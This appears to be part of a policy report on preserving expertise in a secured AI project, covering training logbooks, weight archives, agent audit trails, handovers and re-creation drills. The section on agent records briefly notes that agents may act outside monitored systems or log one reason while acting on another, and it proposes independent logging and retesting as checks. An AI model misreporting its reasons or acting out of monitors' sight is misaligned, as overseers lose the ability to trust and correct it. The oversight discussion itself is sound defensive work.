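In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the daily logbook of its training. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explained that the notes would help other researchers build on the work and show how much human effort an unstable run takes. The 114-page logbook covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. A page of notes called *OPT-175B* estimates that the job ran for only 52 to 59 percent of the training period.

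The record of failures is the most useful part for a successor. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team did when the model suddenly got worse at predicting text. Lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier saved state worked, provided that one warning indicator was still healthy at the restart point. The team also tried a simpler training algorithm but switched back when progress soon stalled, and a file of the final settings would not show that attempt.

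Marin, an open AI project, has published a more recent account of this kind. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says the project logs the settings, code versions, datasets and results of every step. Marin's retrospective on the model lists the fixes that failed to stop repeated spikes in the training loss, including one that staff accidentally switched off for a few thousand training steps. Staff finally changed the model's architecture, which they had considered doing at the start but decided against because a smaller model and a trial of a larger one had both been stable without the change. An engineer who later wonders whether the change is necessary can therefore find out why it was made.

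Marin's staff also found that their code did not match the data they had used. A bundle of mathematics data included questions from a test called GSM8K. They corrected the code to leave those questions out, but the cluster had already stored a copy of the old bundle, and the training run used it. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on that test, because it had learned the questions in a different format. Anyone reading the corrected code would have thought the data were clean. A log should therefore record a fingerprint of the data the machines read, which is a short string that changes if the data change.

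A secured project could not use what companies publish to fill gaps in its own logs. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the public documents of 41 models, or groups of related models, against 24 criteria for explaining how they were pretrained. Those with open weights but little else met 5.19 criteria on average, and those that outsiders could largely reproduce met 16.07. Newer releases were often less informative. In 24 comparisons of successive releases, developers stopped meeting a criterion 38 times and started meeting one 28 times. None of the 27 open-weight entries met the criterion for access to training code. Companies may keep much better records internally, but a government would have to obtain those before the people who understand them leave.

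*AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which agents train models, has a log template that a secured project could adapt. Each entry gives the status (completed, failed or blocked), what prompted the experiment, the settings, the exact result and where the files are. Two more fields would help fill gaps that configuration files leave. One would record how far a setting can move before the run fails, and the other would record which incident led to a safety restriction.

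### Archives that still run

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including users' attachment to particular models, research on old models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The company also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had not seen other AI labs go this far.

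Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use it, but the company does not promise this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

Anthropic did not make these commitments to preserve know-how, and they would preserve only part of it. They cover weights and reports but not the training code, the data or the software that runs the model. They also last only as long as the company does. If a government merged Anthropic into a national project, the commitments could lapse just when the project most needed the old models, unless the terms of the takeover renewed them.

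Some open projects archive much more. *SwaFlow* (2026) releases 386 full training states, and a researcher can resume training from any of them. It also releases the data order, code and configuration of every run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases enough models, code and datasets for outsiders to retrace every stage. A secured project could keep the same materials in secret, along with the exact software environment and some machines that can run it.

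The only way to be sure that an archive works is to run the model from it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a reader suggested restarting old models from time to time and noted that reinstalling the software they depend on might not be trivial. The reader was thinking of the models' interests, but a yearly restart would also be a good test of the archive. Someone who had not assembled the archive would install everything on an empty machine and compare the model's answers with stored ones.

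A complete archive is the most valuable thing a thief could take, so the project might require two people with separate keys to open it. But then the project loses access if either person loses a key. If each has a 5 percent chance of losing theirs, the chance of losing access is about 10 percent. If three people have keys and any two can open the archive, that chance falls below 1 percent, and a thief still needs two keys.

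### Records of what agents did and why

Software can save every command that an agent runs, but the list may not explain a decision. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) observes that the usual tracking tools show what a system ran, but not why a research claim is correct. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), warns that steps taken outside the monitored system leave no trace, and that an agent may log one reason while acting on another.

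Researchers have begun to address parts of this problem. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant in which separate software, rather than the agent, records each tool the agent uses, the model behind it and the files it reads and writes, with a fingerprint of each. Such a record might have revealed Marin's outdated data. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) must save their plans before running the experiments, and one command regenerates the reported numbers without any AI. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) also covers decisions, with logs that show who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what to record.

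A secured project could combine these methods and have a person approve any change to a safeguard after reading why the safeguard exists. It could also test some of the logged reasons. If an agent logged that it rejected a dataset because of duplicates, staff can remove the duplicates and run the agent again. If the agent still rejects the dataset, the logged reason is incomplete.

### Journals and review across compartments

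Good logs, even with a search tool like Terrier, help only people who are allowed to read them. An internal classified journal would let more people read some of the findings. Teams would submit short articles on their methods, including those that failed, and a reviewer from another compartment would try to follow them. A reviewer who does not share the team's habits is more likely to notice that an article omits a step the team thought too obvious to mention.

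The nearest precedent for having staff write articles is Oppenheimer's wartime colloquium at Los Alamos, though that consisted of talks. NASA's experience with its lessons-learned database suggests that requiring people to contribute will not be enough. A project could count articles towards promotion and give equal credit for those about failed experiments, though there is no direct evidence that this would overcome people's reluctance to write about mistakes.

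Most staff might see only an article's title and the name of someone to ask. If even a title would reveal too much, a few reviewers with access to several compartments could read the articles and pass on warnings. Those reviewers would be attractive targets for a spy, because each could betray more than one compartment.

### Handovers before a transfer to government

The best evidence for working in pairs comes from the Glasgow sapphire measurements and the Astute program, where outside experts arrived only after the work had run into trouble. A government planning to take over an AI developer could arrange such help in advance, while the company's staff were still there.

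For each critical skill, a successor could first do the task with the current holder present and then do it alone, including at least one repair of an unfamiliar fault. The handover would be complete only after the solo stage. Successors should have their clearances before training starts. Otherwise, at the rates in the takeover example, 30 percent of the training would go to people who could not stay.

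This would take a lot of skilled time. If handing over each of 50 skills took one current holder and two successors half their time for three months, the total would be almost 19 person-years. It would also increase the risk of a leak. If there are 150 current holders, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, adding 100 successors with the same chance raises the risk of at least one leak from about 14 to 22 percent. The project cannot bring this risk back down by letting holders go, because they take their knowledge with them.

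### A re-creation drill

A project whose records look good may not find out what is missing until it needs them. A re-creation drill would test the records earlier. A team with none of the original authors would rebuild a small model from the records alone, and every question it had to ask an author would mark a gap. The design below is a proposal, and a project should adjust the pass marks after its first few drills.

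The model can be small enough to make the drill practical. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports rebuilding the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, from random weights. When training resumed, the logging software truncated its own files, and the full evaluation curve survived only in the console output. A drill should catch this kind of fault. A secured project would learn most from rebuilding a small model that it had trained about a year earlier with the same data tools and code as its large ones.

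1. **Preparation.** A referee seals the original model's test results. The authors also train it several times with different random starting points, to show how much the results normally vary.
2. **Team.** Four competent engineers who did not work on the model get six weeks, or 24 weeks of work in all.
3. **Inputs.** They receive the archived code, data, logs and articles, and enough computing power for two full attempts. They do not receive the finished weights.
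4. **Questions.** They may ask the authors questions only in writing, through the referee, as in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment. Before receiving an answer, they write down where they searched and what they would have guessed.
5. **Hidden faults.** The referee plants two faults, such as an outdated copy of a dataset or a missing cleaning step.
6. **Repair.** The referee sorts the questions by cause: nobody recorded the answer, the team could not find it, the team could not understand it, or access rules blocked it. The authors then correct the records, and a new team repeats the parts that failed.

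| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Performance and safety tests | Within the range of the authors' repeated runs |
| Questions to authors | No more than five, and none that the team needed answered to finish |
| Hidden faults | Both found before the final training run |
| Reasons for past choices | Eight of ten explained correctly, including every safety restriction |
| Time | Six weeks or less |

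The number of questions would be misleading without the other measures. For example, nobody would have thought to ask about the impurity in Fogbank. A team may also guess wrong and never realize it should have asked.

A strong team could pass because of its general knowledge, even if the records were poor. Giving a second team only published papers would show how much the records added. If both teams passed, the project could protect some of those records less heavily, or keep fewer of them.

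Agents complicate the test, because a model trained on the project's internal documents may already contain the recipe. One drill could allow agents and the next could forbid them, since the project might have to rebuild something while its best model was unavailable. Training a small model is also a poor test of whether staff can run a large cluster. OPT-175B's staff had to replace more than 100 machines in two months, and few such failures would occur in a small run. A relief crew could practise running a large cluster separately, by restarting a large run from a saved state and operating it for a day.

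The drill would give four more people knowledge of a whole recipe. Choosing people who are already due to join those compartments would reduce this security risk and make the drill part of their training. The list of gaps also needs protection, because a saboteur could use it to identify the people whose loss would hurt the project most.

### Retention in published designs

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out seven safety features for an AI project under the US government's direct control. They cover reporting, emergency pauses, a board with binding powers, auditing, intelligence on rivals, verification of treaties and automated research. None is about retaining know-how, and she mentions knowledge transfer only when she recommends frequent contact, such as weekly meetings, between the safety, compliance and risk-monitoring teams.

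Some of her safeguards would help anyway. Before each major stage, technical teams would have to give the board a written argument, with evidence, that going ahead is safe. Those documents would preserve reasons that might otherwise stay in people's heads. Auditors who could look into every team would also be well placed to notice when only one person still had a particular skill.

Her plan for pauses doesn't address how staff would maintain their skills. She expects the project will probably have to stop development at times, because researchers may not be able to show that a more powerful model is safe. During a long pause, staff would get no practice at large training runs and might become overconfident, as American weapons designers did after 1958. The plan could list the skills staff should keep practicing on small models.

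She also wants one designated person to carry out any order to halt a training run, including an order from the president. She suggests rotating this duty among senior staff, which would give several people experience of it. A trained deputy would still be sensible, because the project would depend on one person at any given time.

Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt a national project's models and compete to sell access to them. The aim is to spread the benefits and limit the project's power, but the arrangement would also let people outside the project keep practicing how to adapt models, though not how to pretrain them. The partnership that Harris and Harris propose might keep more of the original staff, though that is not its main purpose.

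Hastings-Woodhouse's design could include retention without adding another department. Before it approves a large training run, the board could also ask how many people currently have each critical skill and what the latest re-creation drill found.
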